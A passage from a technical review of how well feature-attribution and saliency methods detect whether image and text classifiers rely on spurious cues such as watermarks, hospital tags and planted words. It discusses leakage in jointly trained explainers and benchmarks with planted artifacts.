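where the sum runs over the features in S. If S follows a particular distribution and the attributions add up to the right total, the minimum is at the exact Shapley values. Whether they measure a causal effect depends on v. By default, FastSHAP uses another trained network to estimate the observational expectation, so a perfectly trained explainer would give the cue 0.20 in model B, which ignores it. Users can choose the interventional version instead. On bank marketing data, FastSHAP was accurate with either one, and the sampling methods needed at least 200 runs of the model per explanation to match it.

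| Explainer | Target | Can the target credit a cue the model ignores? |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | Predictive information about the output | Yes |
| CXPlain | Rise in error when a feature is masked | No |
| FastSHAP, default | Observational Shapley values | Yes |
| FastSHAP, interventional | Interventional Shapley values | No |

The usual evaluations do little to check these answers. Schwab and Karlen masked the top-rated 30% of pixels in pictures of gorillas and zebras, and CXPlain beat LIME, but CXPlain had been trained on the effects of masking. They also praised its maps for focusing on the gorilla, while LIME and SHAP assigned importance to the wall behind it. But the classifier may have used the wall, and a sensible-looking map cannot rule this out. FastSHAP's image tests measured how well a network trained on partly hidden pictures could recover the classifier's output, but such a network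 can use a cue that the classifier ignores.

### Predictions hidden in the choice of features

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found that L2X's selector can pass the answer to the predictor through its choice of features, because it receives the whole input and can compute the answer from it. This problem does not depend on cues in the data.

Suppose every picture of a cat or dog has two white corners. The selector picks the left corner for cats and the right corner for dogs, and the predictor learns this code:

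| Picture | Selected feature | Predictor's answer | Probability of that answer from the corner's value alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Left corner, white | Cat | 50% |
| Dog | Right corner, white | Dog | 50% |

The predictor is always right, so training does not correct the selection. Someone looking through the explanations would see the right corner highlighted in every dog picture, just as they would if the dog pictures had a watermark there. But the only association is between the label and the selector's choice, and training the explainer created it. The corner itself is not associated with the label, and the classifier does not rely on it.

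Jethani and colleagues proved that such codes are optimal for a broad class of jointly trained methods. If the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the method penalizes each selected feature, the best solution selects at most one feature. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, more than the ten positions needed to encode the digit. Those pixels form more than 300,000 pairs, enough to encode probabilities as well. When Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to select one pixel from each image, its predictor was right 96.0% of the time, nearly as often as a network that saw the whole image (97.8%).

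A code can also hide a feature that affects the output. Suppose a, b and c are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a model outputs a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. The selector can show a in the first case and b in the second. The predictor then recovers every output without seeing c, although changing c alone changes the output whenever a and b differ. This is another case where a model relies on a feature that is independent of its output. In a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, a blood test for heart damage may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting death. An explanation that shows only the chosen image omits the blood test.

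Leakage can occur without joint training. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that explanations made for the predicted class can make that class look more likely than it is by leaving out features that count against it.

### REAL-X and EVAL-X

To prevent this, Jethani and colleagues train the predictor without the selector. They hide each feature with probability ½, whatever the input, and train the predictor on what remains. The positions of the visible features then carry no information about the label, so the predictor cannot learn a code. REAL-X trains a selector to choose a small set of features that works well with this predictor. EVAL-X uses a predictor trained in the same way to grade any method's selections. In the example with the white corners, EVAL-X's predictor would give cat and dog 50% each.

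The table shows the results on handwritten digits. INVASE is another jointly trained method, and BASE-X is a control that uses the same optimisation as REAL-X but trains the two networks jointly.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The pixels L2X selected predicted the digit barely better than guessing among ten digits. BASE-X's low score suggests that REAL-X's advantage comes from training the predictor separately. On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0% and BASE-X from 74.3% to 51.7%.

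Two radiologists also ranked the four methods' selections on 50 of the X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, while the others ranged from 2.29 to 3.57. The radiologists judged whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis, not whether a classifier used them. If a classifier relied on a hospital tag, an explanation that correctly highlighted the tag would rank badly.

On synthetic data with a feature that, like c, switches between two formulas, REAL-X always selected that feature. L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. But REAL-X also selected more features that had no role in the label. These made up as much as 10.7% of its selections, compared with at most 3.1% of INVASE's.

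EVAL-X can miss some codes. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, call an explanation encoding if knowing which features it selected provides information about the label beyond the features' values. They prove that no encoding explanation can get the best possible EVAL-X score. But if an explanation may show only one feature, an encoding one can still score higher than a non-encoding one. In their version of the switch example, the label matches the relevant feature 90% of the time. Showing a or b according to c lets EVAL-X predict the label with 70% probability, while always showing c leaves it at 50%. They also prove that their own measure, STRIPE-X, ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. Retraining a model on the selected features doesn't solve the problem, because the new model can learn the code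 too.

Even without a code, REAL-X and EVAL-X measure predictive information. In the majority-vote example, EVAL-X would give the correct output a probability of 0.9 when shown a matching cue and 0.75 when shown a matching vote. It would therefore score the cue higher, even though the model ignores it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives evidence that this weakness matters in practice. It built explanations of film-review classifiers from their predicted labels alone. One method chose words by a likelihood ratio between word and label, and EVAL-X did not flag its explanations at any length from 10 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words). An explanation can therefore get a high EVAL-X score even if it contains almost no information about the model.

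Newer methods prevent codes in other ways. The selector in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) chooses features without access to the full input, so it cannot first work out the answer from all the features. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, return to joint training but replace hidden features with random draws from the data instead of zeros, so the predictor cannot easily detect which features are hidden. In their tests, Hide&Seek and REAL-X typically found the switch in 100% of cases, INVASE in about 51% and L2X in about 58%. According to the theory, a code can hide the switch in at least half of the cases, because the predictor can learn to read a zero as "the switch is positive".

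Ellinson and colleagues also tested the methods on strongly correlated features. They took real credit-card records, including bills and payments from consecutive months, and generated labels from known formulas. The table shows what share of the selected features played no part in the label, given as a range across six formulas.

| Method | Independent features | Correlated credit data |
|---|---|---|
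| Hide&Seek | 0–4% | 0–39% |
| INVASE | 0–9% | 0–31% |
| REAL-X | 1–15% | 11–41% |

We would expect this result if explainers select correlated features, but the credit data differ from the independent features in other ways too. The test also compares the selected features with those in the label's formula, rather than with those a fixed classifier relies on. A network trained on correlated features might itself rely on features outside the formula.

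### When the cue appears without the signal

A trained explainer can fail in two ways on an input that breaks the correlation. First, it may be trained to predict the wrong quantity for the question. For example, model B outputs the signal, so at s = 0 and c = 1 its output is 0, but the observational Shapley value of the cue is still ½ [(0.9 − 0.5) + (0 − 0)] = 0.20. A perfect FastSHAP explainer with default settings would return this value, even though the cue has no effect on the model's output.

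L2X behaves differently in the majority-vote example. When the cue disagrees with the majority, the best single feature is a vote that agrees with the majority, so a perfect selector drops the cue. The explanations would then suggest that the model usually relies on the cue but ignores it when it disagrees with the majority, although the model never uses the cue.

The second kind of failure can happen even with a causal target. FastSHAP's guarantee of exact values covers only inputs that its training distribution can produce. Suppose the cue always matches the signal in training, and we train FastSHAP to predict interventional values for model A. Calculating the targets involves running model A on inputs with only one of the two, but the explainer itself never receives such an input. The correct value for the cue is 0.4(c − ½), and 0.4(s − ½) fits the training data equally well. An explainer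 that learned the second formula would be wrong at s = 0 and c = 1:

| | Signal | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Correct interventional values | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Explainer that reads only the signal | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Same explainer after normalisation | −0.1 | 0 |

FastSHAP's optional normalisation compares the sum of the attributions with the model's output and divides the difference equally among the features. This brings the values closer to the correct ones overall, but here it gives the cue an attribution of zero, although the cue raised the output by 0.4. The difference before normalisation was also 0.4, which the user could at least take as a sign that something is wrong.

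The same could happen with pictures. If every cat in the training set has a watermark in the corner and the classifier relies on it, the explainer might learn to highlight that corner whenever the picture shows a cat. The classifier might then label a watermarked dog as a cat, while the explainer doesn't highlight the watermark. CXPlain could make this mistake too, because it predicts the effect of masking parts of a new picture without masking them.

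Schwab and Karlen estimate the uncertainty of CXPlain's attributions by training several explainers on random resamples of the data and measuring how much their attributions vary. Greater variation was associated with larger errors on unseen digits. But if the original data contain no dogs with watermarks, neither do the resamples, so the explainers could all give the same wrong attribution. In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) try to detect poor explanations and improve them with additional computation. This would help only if the detector flagged the unusual input.

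A direct test would train an explainer on data with a cue and then break the correlation, but none of the experiments described here does this. *Hide&Seek* comes closest, but its tests with correlated features use the same correlations for training and testing. For a suspected watermark, the user can check without relying on the explainer by covering the mark and rerunning the classifier.

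## Planted artifacts that a model must use

To score an explanation method, researchers need to know already how much the model relies on a cue. In the worked examples we could read this off the formula, and Goyal and colleagues measured it by redrawing their bars in another colour. Zhou and colleagues forced an ordinary trained network to rely on a cue by making everything else useless for the task.

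A set of X-rays might come from a general hospital and a cancer centre, with the cancer centre stamping a time in the corner of its images. A network trained on them could use the stamp, or it could read the X-rays properly and ignore it. We need to know which it does before we can tell whether an explanation map that highlights the stamp is right.

### Reassigning the labels

1. Keep each picture's label with probability r, and otherwise flip it.
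2. Add an artifact, such as a watermark, to the pictures whose new label is positive. Leave the others alone.
3. Train a network on the result, and measure its accuracy on new pictures prepared in the same way.

A network that ignores the artifact can be right at most max(r, 1 − r) of the time. With r = 0.8, even perfect recognition of the original classes gives only 80% accuracy. With r = 0.5, the new labels are random, so nothing in the original picture helps predict them. Accuracy above the bound must come from the artifact or from luck. Luck is easy to rule out, since the chance of getting 95% of 200 test pictures right by guessing is less than one in 10⁴³.

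If r = 1, the bound is 100% and the guarantee disappears. The watermark still predicts the label perfectly, but so does the animal, and the network may use either or both. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in a 2020 benchmark by Adebayo and colleagues, which paired dogs and birds with different backgrounds. Adebayo and colleagues counted the background as the only correct thing to highlight because a network trained on these pictures did well on the backgrounds alone. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it also did well on the animals alone. They add that cutting the dog out of a picture leaves a dog-shaped hole, so the "background" still shows which animal was there.

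Zhou and colleagues accept attribution anywhere in the area that any of the artifacts could have changed, because a network can use an artifact's absence as well as its presence. Suppose positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network could classify a picture as negative because the top is empty, and a correct map would then highlight the empty top edge. A benchmark that accepted only the bottom watermark would mark this map wrong.

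*AttributionLab*'s warning about perfect accuracy also applies to planted features. In its example, both the central objects and those near the edge determined the label, but a network reached 100% training accuracy using only the ones near the edge. Similarly, a network might recognise a watermark from one letter, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that it uses every pixel of the watermark. This matters less for a score that counts attribution anywhere in the watermark region as correct.

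*AttributionLab*'s hand-set weights allow a stricter test. Its main network counts the pixels of each colour and reports the most common colour, so every coloured pixel matters equally. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, highlighted the right pixels but gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. But the network was never trained, and *AttributionLab* acknowledges that an evaluation based only on such networks might be biased. It offers the test as a sanity check.

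### Five artifacts in bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 Flickr photographs of each of several bird species that networks often confuse. They trained 100 networks with r = 0.5, each on a random pair of similar species and one of five artifacts: blurred edges, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise, or a watermark reading "IMG" and four digits. For the 70 networks that were right more than 95% of the time, they measured what share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, fell in the region the artifact could change, and they expected it to be nearly 100%.

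None of the five methods (Gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in the region when the region covered 40% of the picture. Attribution scattered at random would have scored 40%.

But 100% may be too much to ask. Label reassignment proves that the network needs the region, but not that it uses nothing else. Take the dimmed centre, and suppose that in an untouched photograph the centre and the surroundings have the same brightness b, which varies from photograph to photograph. The artifact lowers the centre by 0.2 when the label y is 1:

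centre = b − 0.2y

surroundings = b

surroundings − centre = 0.2y

The difference in brightness between the altered area and its surroundings gives the label exactly. A network that computes this difference relies equally on both areas, so a correct map of it would score 50%. The surroundings are a suppressor, since they only remove the photograph's own brightness. The same could happen with shifted colours or blurred edges, which are easiest to recognise by comparison with the rest of the picture. It is less of a concern with a watermark, whose text is recognisable by itself.

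High scores would also have been ambiguous, because every fully trained network relied on an artifact that correlated perfectly with the label. These results therefore belong in the top-left cell of the introduction's table, where attribution should be high whether a method tracks causal effect or correlation. Low scores are more informative, because a method that misses an artifact with both properties is a poor guide to either.

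Zhou and colleagues' next test does better in this respect. They computed the maps at several stages of training, as each network's accuracy rose. The dataset and the look of the artifacts stayed the same, so neither the association with the label nor visual prominence could explain a change in attribution. Attribution should have risen with reliance, but it did so consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. For the other combinations of method and artifact, the trend was slight or noisy. Even the SHAP result could reflect correlation, because a network's output becomes more correlated with the watermark as the network learns to use it, so an observational method would show a rise too.

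They also varied how visible the artifacts were, for example by changing the watermark's font size from 7 to 15 pixels, while keeping the region the same. SHAP found larger watermarks more easily, which is a drawback for anyone using it to look for artifacts, because people need the most help with the ones they can hardly see. The other combinations showed no consistent trend.

### Making the birds informative again

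In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues raised r from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so that the birds gradually became as informative as the artifact. To say how much attribution the artifact should get, they used Shapley values of accuracy. For a perfect network, accuracy is 0.5 with no information, 1 with the artifact and at most r with only the rest of the picture. This gives:

- Artifact: at least ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − r)] = ½ (1.5 − r)
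- Rest of the picture: at most ½ [(r − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = ½ (r − 0.5)

The total is always 0.5, so the artifact's share should be at least 1.5 − r. This minimum falls from 100% at r = 0.5 to 50% at r = 1.

SHAP's attribution to the watermark fell clearly as r rose. The gradient also stayed in the predicted range for watermarks, but only on pictures that had one. Neither result held for the other artifacts.

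However, the standard itself depends on association. Zhou and colleagues calculated the accuracy "with the artifact" by treating all pictures with the same artifact as indistinguishable and comparing the prediction for one with the label of another, rather than by hiding the bird. Since the artifact determines the label, this always equals the network's ordinary accuracy, whatever the network uses. For r = 1, the standard would still assign the watermark half the credit even if the network recognised every bird and ignored the watermark. Zhou and colleagues call this feature of the calculation somewhat counter-intuitive and leave open whether it is reasonable.

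A method that divided credit by association would also have shown this fall. The artifact alone raises accuracy above chance by 0.5 and the bird alone by r − 0.5, so dividing credit in proportion gives the artifact a share of 0.5/r, which falls from 100% to 50% as r rises from 0.5 to 1. Covering the watermark and rerunning each network would have shown how much the networks' reliance on it actually fell.

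### "A" and "the" in beer reviews

For text, Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled 12,000 beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Their network used attention, a mechanism that gives each word a weight and combines the words in proportion to their weights. Researchers often treat these weights as attributions, but this practice is disputed.

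The network was right more than 97% of the time, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words. The average over 11 training runs was 10.3%. This is probably because the network mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies attention. The vector for "beer" in "the beer" can then carry information about the article, so the network can use the article by attending to "beer".

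In a harder version, the articles matched the label in only one half of each review. In the other half, they were all "a" or all "the" at random. In one run the attention fell only on the informative articles, but this did not hold up when Zhou and colleagues repeated the training. They also tested models that first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone. One version missed some of the informative articles and instead selected uninformative ones that resembled them. These had no association with the label and, according to Zhou and colleagues, no effect on the classifier.

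### Planted words

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) kept the real reviews and labels in the training set and added 20% more examples in which invented words determined the label. In the simplest version, one invented word meant label 0 and another meant label 1. In the "ordered pair" version, both words appeared and their order determined the label. The surrounding text came from randomly chosen reviews, so it did not predict the label in these examples, as with r = 0.5.

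Two checks showed that networks trained on the mixed data relied on the planted words. These networks were right on at least 99.7% of new examples with planted words, while networks trained only on the original data were right on 50%. Bastings and colleagues then ranked the words in each text by attribution and measured precision, the share of top-ranked words that were planted. The table gives this precision for short film reviews, with BERT and with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time.

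| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

BERT and the LSTM learned from the same data and used the planted words about equally well, so neither the words' association with the labels nor the models' reliance on them can explain why gradient × input succeeds on one model and fails on the other. Small technical choices mattered as much. A word's gradient is a vector, and averaging its entries instead of taking its length reduced precision on BERT from 0.99 to about 0.4. Replacing the zero baseline in Integrated Gradients with BERT's mask token raised precision from 0.29 to 0.71. When a map misses a cue, the miss may therefore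 be due more to the method's settings than to the model.

The ordered pair nearly separates the causal account from the correlational one. Both words appear in every example with the pair, whatever its label, so neither word's presence is associated with the label. A method that looked for words associated with a label would find neither, but the gradient on BERT ranked both at the top almost every time. The separation isn't complete, because the order of the words is still associated with the label.

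### Letters and boxes

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Joon Sik Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduces SMERF, a benchmark of pictures simple enough to test every combination of objects. Each picture has a black background and may contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, in random places, which gives 12 combinations. Kim and colleagues labelled the pictures by one of seven rules, trained a network, and checked its accuracy on each combination separately. Because some combinations differ by a single object, near-perfect accuracy on all of them shows which objects can change the network's decision.

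The more complicated rules contain both of the informative kinds of case. Under one of them, the letter decides the label if the small box is present (A means 0, B means 1). If the small box is absent, the large box decides (present means 1). Two combinations have no defined label, and if the other ten are equally common, we get:

| Object | Labelled 1 with the object | Labelled 1 without it | When it affects the label |
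|---|---|---|---|
| Small box | 50% | 50% | It decides which other object counts |
| Large box | 80% | 20% | Only when the small box is absent |

The small box has no association with the label, but the network relies on it. In a picture with both boxes and a letter, the large box has no effect on the decision, even though it is associated with the label across the dataset.

Kim and colleagues tested ten leading methods, some in several versions, and counted a result as a success if more than half of the attribution fell on the relevant objects. When a single object decided the label, most methods succeeded on average, but Gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and Guided Backprop did not. Under the five complicated rules, only one version of LRP succeeded on every combination, and only for one rule. Results were worse when the backgrounds were photographs of baseball stadiums.

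In these failures, objects seem to have received attribution simply because they were visible on a black background, not because they were associated with the label. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted essentially every object in the example pictures, whatever the rule. In one picture, the large box appeared to be the most important object for a network that used only the letter. The large box was unrelated to the label under that rule, so association cannot have drawn attribution to it. More generally, attribution moved from relevant to irrelevant objects whenever irrelevant ones were in the picture.

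### Two notions of ground truth

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two things that a benchmark can treat as the right answer. One is the set of features that produce the label in the data. The other is the set of features that influence the trained model, including any spurious ones. They choose the second and measure it on the model itself, by removing a part S from an input x and recording the change in the output:

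g = f(x) − f(x without S)

This makes the label reassignment unnecessary and also works for inaccurate models. The measurement depends on removing features cleanly, so Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use artificial data that allows this. Their pictures are silhouettes of computer-drawn birds, based on FunnyBirds, a 2023 dataset whose training pictures include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is not unusual input for the network. They also convert the birds' outlines into time series and generate a table with three features.

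The next table shows the similarity between each method's attributions and the measured effects, where 1 is a perfect match. RISE hides random parts of the input many times and averages the results.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
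| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |

The test's design also favours the gradient, which scores 0.98. On the tabular data, the intervention lowers a feature by one of 100 small steps, and a gradient measures almost exactly the effect of a very small step. A larger step could have favoured another method. On the silhouettes, the scores vary so much between pictures (the standard deviation is about 0.4 for most methods) that the ranking means little.

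Removing one part at a time can also miss parts that the network uses. If a picture has two watermarks and either is enough for the network, removing one changes nothing, so the formula gives zero to both. Zhou and colleagues raise the same objection to deletion tests. Even a benchmark based on the model's behaviour therefore has to choose which intervention to use. Measuring behaviour is still the right approach for our question, because it can return zero for a cue that is strongly associated with the label, although Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did not plant such a cue.

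### Cues that act by being absent

A network that has learned "watermark means cat" may also have learned "no watermark means dog". Its answer for an unmarked cat then depends on an empty corner. This causes little difficulty in a table of data, where absence is a value like any other. In the first worked example, the interventional Shapley value of a missing cue in model A is −0.2. But in a picture, a missing watermark has no pixels, and someone looking at a bright patch of floor or grass may not guess what is missing.

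Zhou and colleagues found that the maps often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. They suggest that the network detects watermarks and defaults to "negative" when there are none. They also note that a method such as LIME can hide an existing watermark but cannot easily add a missing one.

Google PAIR's demonstration shows the same difference. It compared networks trained with watermarks on 0%, 50% and 100% of the cats and on none of the dogs. For each test picture, it counted how many of the brightest 0.5% of pixels in the map lay in the watermark's rectangle. In the 100% network most of them did, though somewhat less clearly when the picture had no watermark. In the 50% network, the rectangle still held most of the brightest pixels when the network mistook a marked dog for a cat, but the map rarely highlighted the empty corner when it mistook an unmarked cat for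 a dog.

Google PAIR presents this as a limitation of saliency maps, but part of the difference between the maps may accurately reflect what the networks learned. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, every marked animal in the 50% training set is a cat, but an unmarked one is a dog only two-thirds of the time. In the 100% set, an unmarked animal is always a dog. A network that learned these proportions would rely less on the empty corner in the 50% case, and its maps should show that. Since nobody measured this reliance by adding a watermark to the misclassified cats, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to errors in the method.

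In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the unit's value. This requires only a negative connection from a unit that detects the concept, plus something else that keeps the value up when the concept is missing. Such units seem to be common in image classifiers. Hesse and colleagues took the 100 pictures that most strongly activated each unit in a late layer of VGG19 and pasted a small patch into a corner. A random patch lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68, and a patch chosen because it suppressed the unit lowered it to 0.94.

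Their remedy is to explain a class's score using pictures of other classes. For example, a map of the "dog" score can't highlight a watermark in a picture of an unmarked dog, but it can in a picture of a marked cat. The watermark's attribution should be negative there because it lowers the "dog" score.

They tested the idea on photographs of skin lesions, adding a colourful patch to every benign lesion in the training set. They trained one network normally. For a second, they penalised attribution to the patch in the map of the benign score, an existing way to discourage shortcuts. For a third, they also penalised attribution to the patch in the map of the malignant score. The table shows the share of lesions each network classified correctly.

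| Training | Benign, patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| Penalty on the benign map | 96% | 66% | 88% | 17% |
| Penalty on both maps | 91% | 74% | 88% | 43% |

The second network is much better at classifying malignant lesions without a patch, but adding a patch lowers its accuracy from 88% to 17%, because it had still learned that malignant lesions have no patch. A patch also lowers the third network's accuracy on malignant lesions, by 45 percentage points (last column). Hesse and colleagues nevertheless conclude that this third version successfully removes the bias, because its average accuracy on pictures without patches (81%) equals that of a network trained on unbiased data.

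All three networks learned from the same pictures, so the association in the training data was the same for each. When the patches were on the malignant lesions, the patch's share of the attribution was 47%, 13% and 8% in the three networks, and accuracy dropped by 99, 71 and 45 points. Attribution and reliance fell in the same order, which suggests that the maps reflect more than the correlation in the data. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the penalties pushed attribution down directly. The attribution shares also don't match the size of the effect, since an auditor who saw only 13% of the attribution on the patch would hardly expect it to make the network misdiagnose most malignant lesions.

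### Looking for the cue in the training pictures

If the cue is missing from the test picture, it may still be visible in the pictures the network learned from. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, highlight regions of training pictures instead. They compute the weight change that would reduce the network's error on the test picture, and do the same for a training picture. The more similar the directions of the two changes, the more helpful they consider the training picture for that test picture. To map the regions, they take the gradient of this similarity with respect to the training picture's pixels.

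To test the new method, they trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows and put a red square in the corner of the sheep pictures. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. On one misclassified test picture, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which doesn't explain the mistake. The new method picked out a training picture of a sheep with a red square and highlighted the square.

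They also ran a series with small pictures of dogs, ships and cars, adding a patch to between 0% and 100% of the dogs. As the share rose, the network more often misclassified ships with the patch as dogs, and more of the brightest pixels in the maps for the training pictures lay inside the patch. Because the patch's association with dogs and the network's reliance on it again rose together, the series cannot show which of the two the maps follow.

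In a linear model trained on squared error, this method can credit a cue that the model ignores. The direction in which a picture would change the weights is the picture itself, apart from its sign. The similarity between two such directions is therefore the similarity between the two pictures, apart from sign, and doesn't depend on the model's weights. If a training example has s = 1 and c = 1 and the test example has s = 1 and c = 0, the signal and the cue get attributions of equal size, even if the model gives the cue no weight. In a deep network, the direction also depends on the features the network has learned. But Bacha and George did not test a network that saw the patch in training and learned to ignore it, so we do not know whether their maps would still highlight the patch.

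## A hospital tag on hand X-rays and false alarms

Zhou and colleagues mostly tested networks that relied on the planted artifact, so their results provide little evidence about false alarms. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) also tested networks that did not rely on the artifact. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, they reported that popular attribution methods still assigned importance to a hospital tag on an X-ray. Whether this means that the methods show correlations in the data depends on what those networks were trained on.

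### Three artifacts and three measures

The main task was to sort X-rays of children's hands into five age groups. The other two were to grade arthritis in knee X-rays and to recognise ten breeds of dog. The three artifacts were a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues added an artifact to the training pictures of a single class, such as the pre-puberty hands, to make a network rely on it.

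They then checked each network's reliance with a "spurious score". For an artifact and a class j, this is

P(the network predicts j with the artifact added | it did not predict j without it)

The score measures the effect of an intervention because only the artifact changes. Adebayo and colleagues called a network "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 for one of the artifacts, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for all three artifacts and every class.

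They compared saliency maps from the two kinds of network in three ways:

- Known-signal detection compares a reliant network's map of a tagged picture with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern compares the two networks' maps of a picture without the tag. If the maps are similar, someone who sees only untagged pictures has no warning that one network is defective.
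- False alarm compares the two networks' maps of a tagged picture. A variant compares the normal network's map with the tag-only map. High values are bad.

They measured similarity with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. They counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for the tag.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
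|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands: known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands: normal network against tag-only map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Hands: false alarm, between networks | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Hands: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Dogs: known-signal detection | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs: normal network against tag-only map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

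On the hands, the normal networks' maps were 0.09 to 0.21 less similar to the tag-only map than the reliant networks' maps were. On the dogs, the difference almost disappeared. For the gradient it reversed, and the maps of networks that ignored the tag looked more like the tag-only map (0.76) than the maps of networks that relied on it (0.71). Guided Backprop had the best detection scores on all three tasks, but also the highest similarity between normal networks' maps and the tag-only map. We would expect this from a method that largely redraws the edges in a picture.

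The methods did much worse on blur. Known-signal detection on the hands fell to between 0.13 and 0.21, although these networks also had spurious scores above 0.85. Reliance and association were both strong for the tag and the blur, so neither easily explains the gap. Visual prominence might explain it, since white letters stand out and a blurred background doesn't. But the blur also covers more of the picture, which can affect the similarity score. Another table in the paper's appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, so the size of the failure is uncertain.

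### What could cause the false alarms?

A correlation between the tag and an age group could explain the false alarms only if it was present in the normal networks' training data. Adebayo and colleagues describe adding artifacts only to the "contaminated" training sets, which they used to create the reliant networks. The normal networks were presumably trained on the original X-rays, where the planted tag never appeared. All four attribution methods compute a map from the network's weights and one X-ray, so they had no other access to the data.

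One possible exception is that hospital X-rays often already contain letters, for example to mark the left hand. If these letters were more common in one age group, a network might have learned to respond to them, and so respond to the planted tag too. In the conference version, Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the original data may contain other spurious cues, but say that their analysis rules out dependence on the three they planted.

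The normal networks therefore belong in the bottom-right cell of the introduction's table, where attributions should be zero whether they reflect association or reliance. The false alarms are a reason to trust the maps less, but they are not evidence that the maps show correlation.

That leaves three explanations, which can overlap. One is the tag's visual prominence. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the distance from a baseline, which was usually black here. A black corner of an X-ray therefore gets no attribution whatever the network does, while a white tag in the same corner gets the full gradient. The plain gradient has no such multiplication and still reached 0.56 on the hands, so this can't explain its results.

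Another is novelty, since a network that has never seen letters in the corner has not been trained to ignore them. Its early layers respond to bright edges anywhere, and this response may raise or lower the class scores in ways that training never corrected. One could test this by adding the tag equally often to training X-rays of every age group, so that it is familiar to the network but uninformative about age. The watermark study in the next section includes such a condition.

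Finally, the tag may have had a small real effect. The spurious score counts only predictions that switch to one particular class. If the tag raised the probability of "pre-puberty" from 10% to 30% in every X-ray without changing the top answer, the score would be zero. The score can also understate the effect when switches are spread across several classes. Suppose the tag gives every picture a 9% chance of switching to each of the other four age groups. The score is then 0.09 for every class, so the network counts as normal, even though 36% of its answers change. With ten dog breeds, the same calculation gives 81%. The real networks were probably far below these limits, but a score below 0.1 doesn't prove that the tag had no effect.

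The plain gradient gives some reason to take this explanation seriously. A gradient map that highlights the tag shows that the output is sensitive to it, but people usually rescale maps before viewing them, so the sensitivity may be very slight. Measuring how far the class scores move when the tag appears, as well as how often the answer switches, would show whether the attribution is out of proportion to the effect.

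Other methods can give a false alarm when a feature's effect on the model is exactly zero. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) found that Grad-CAM and several related methods could highlight the lower part of a picture in networks that could not use that part. This happened even in a realistic network that classified photographs well.

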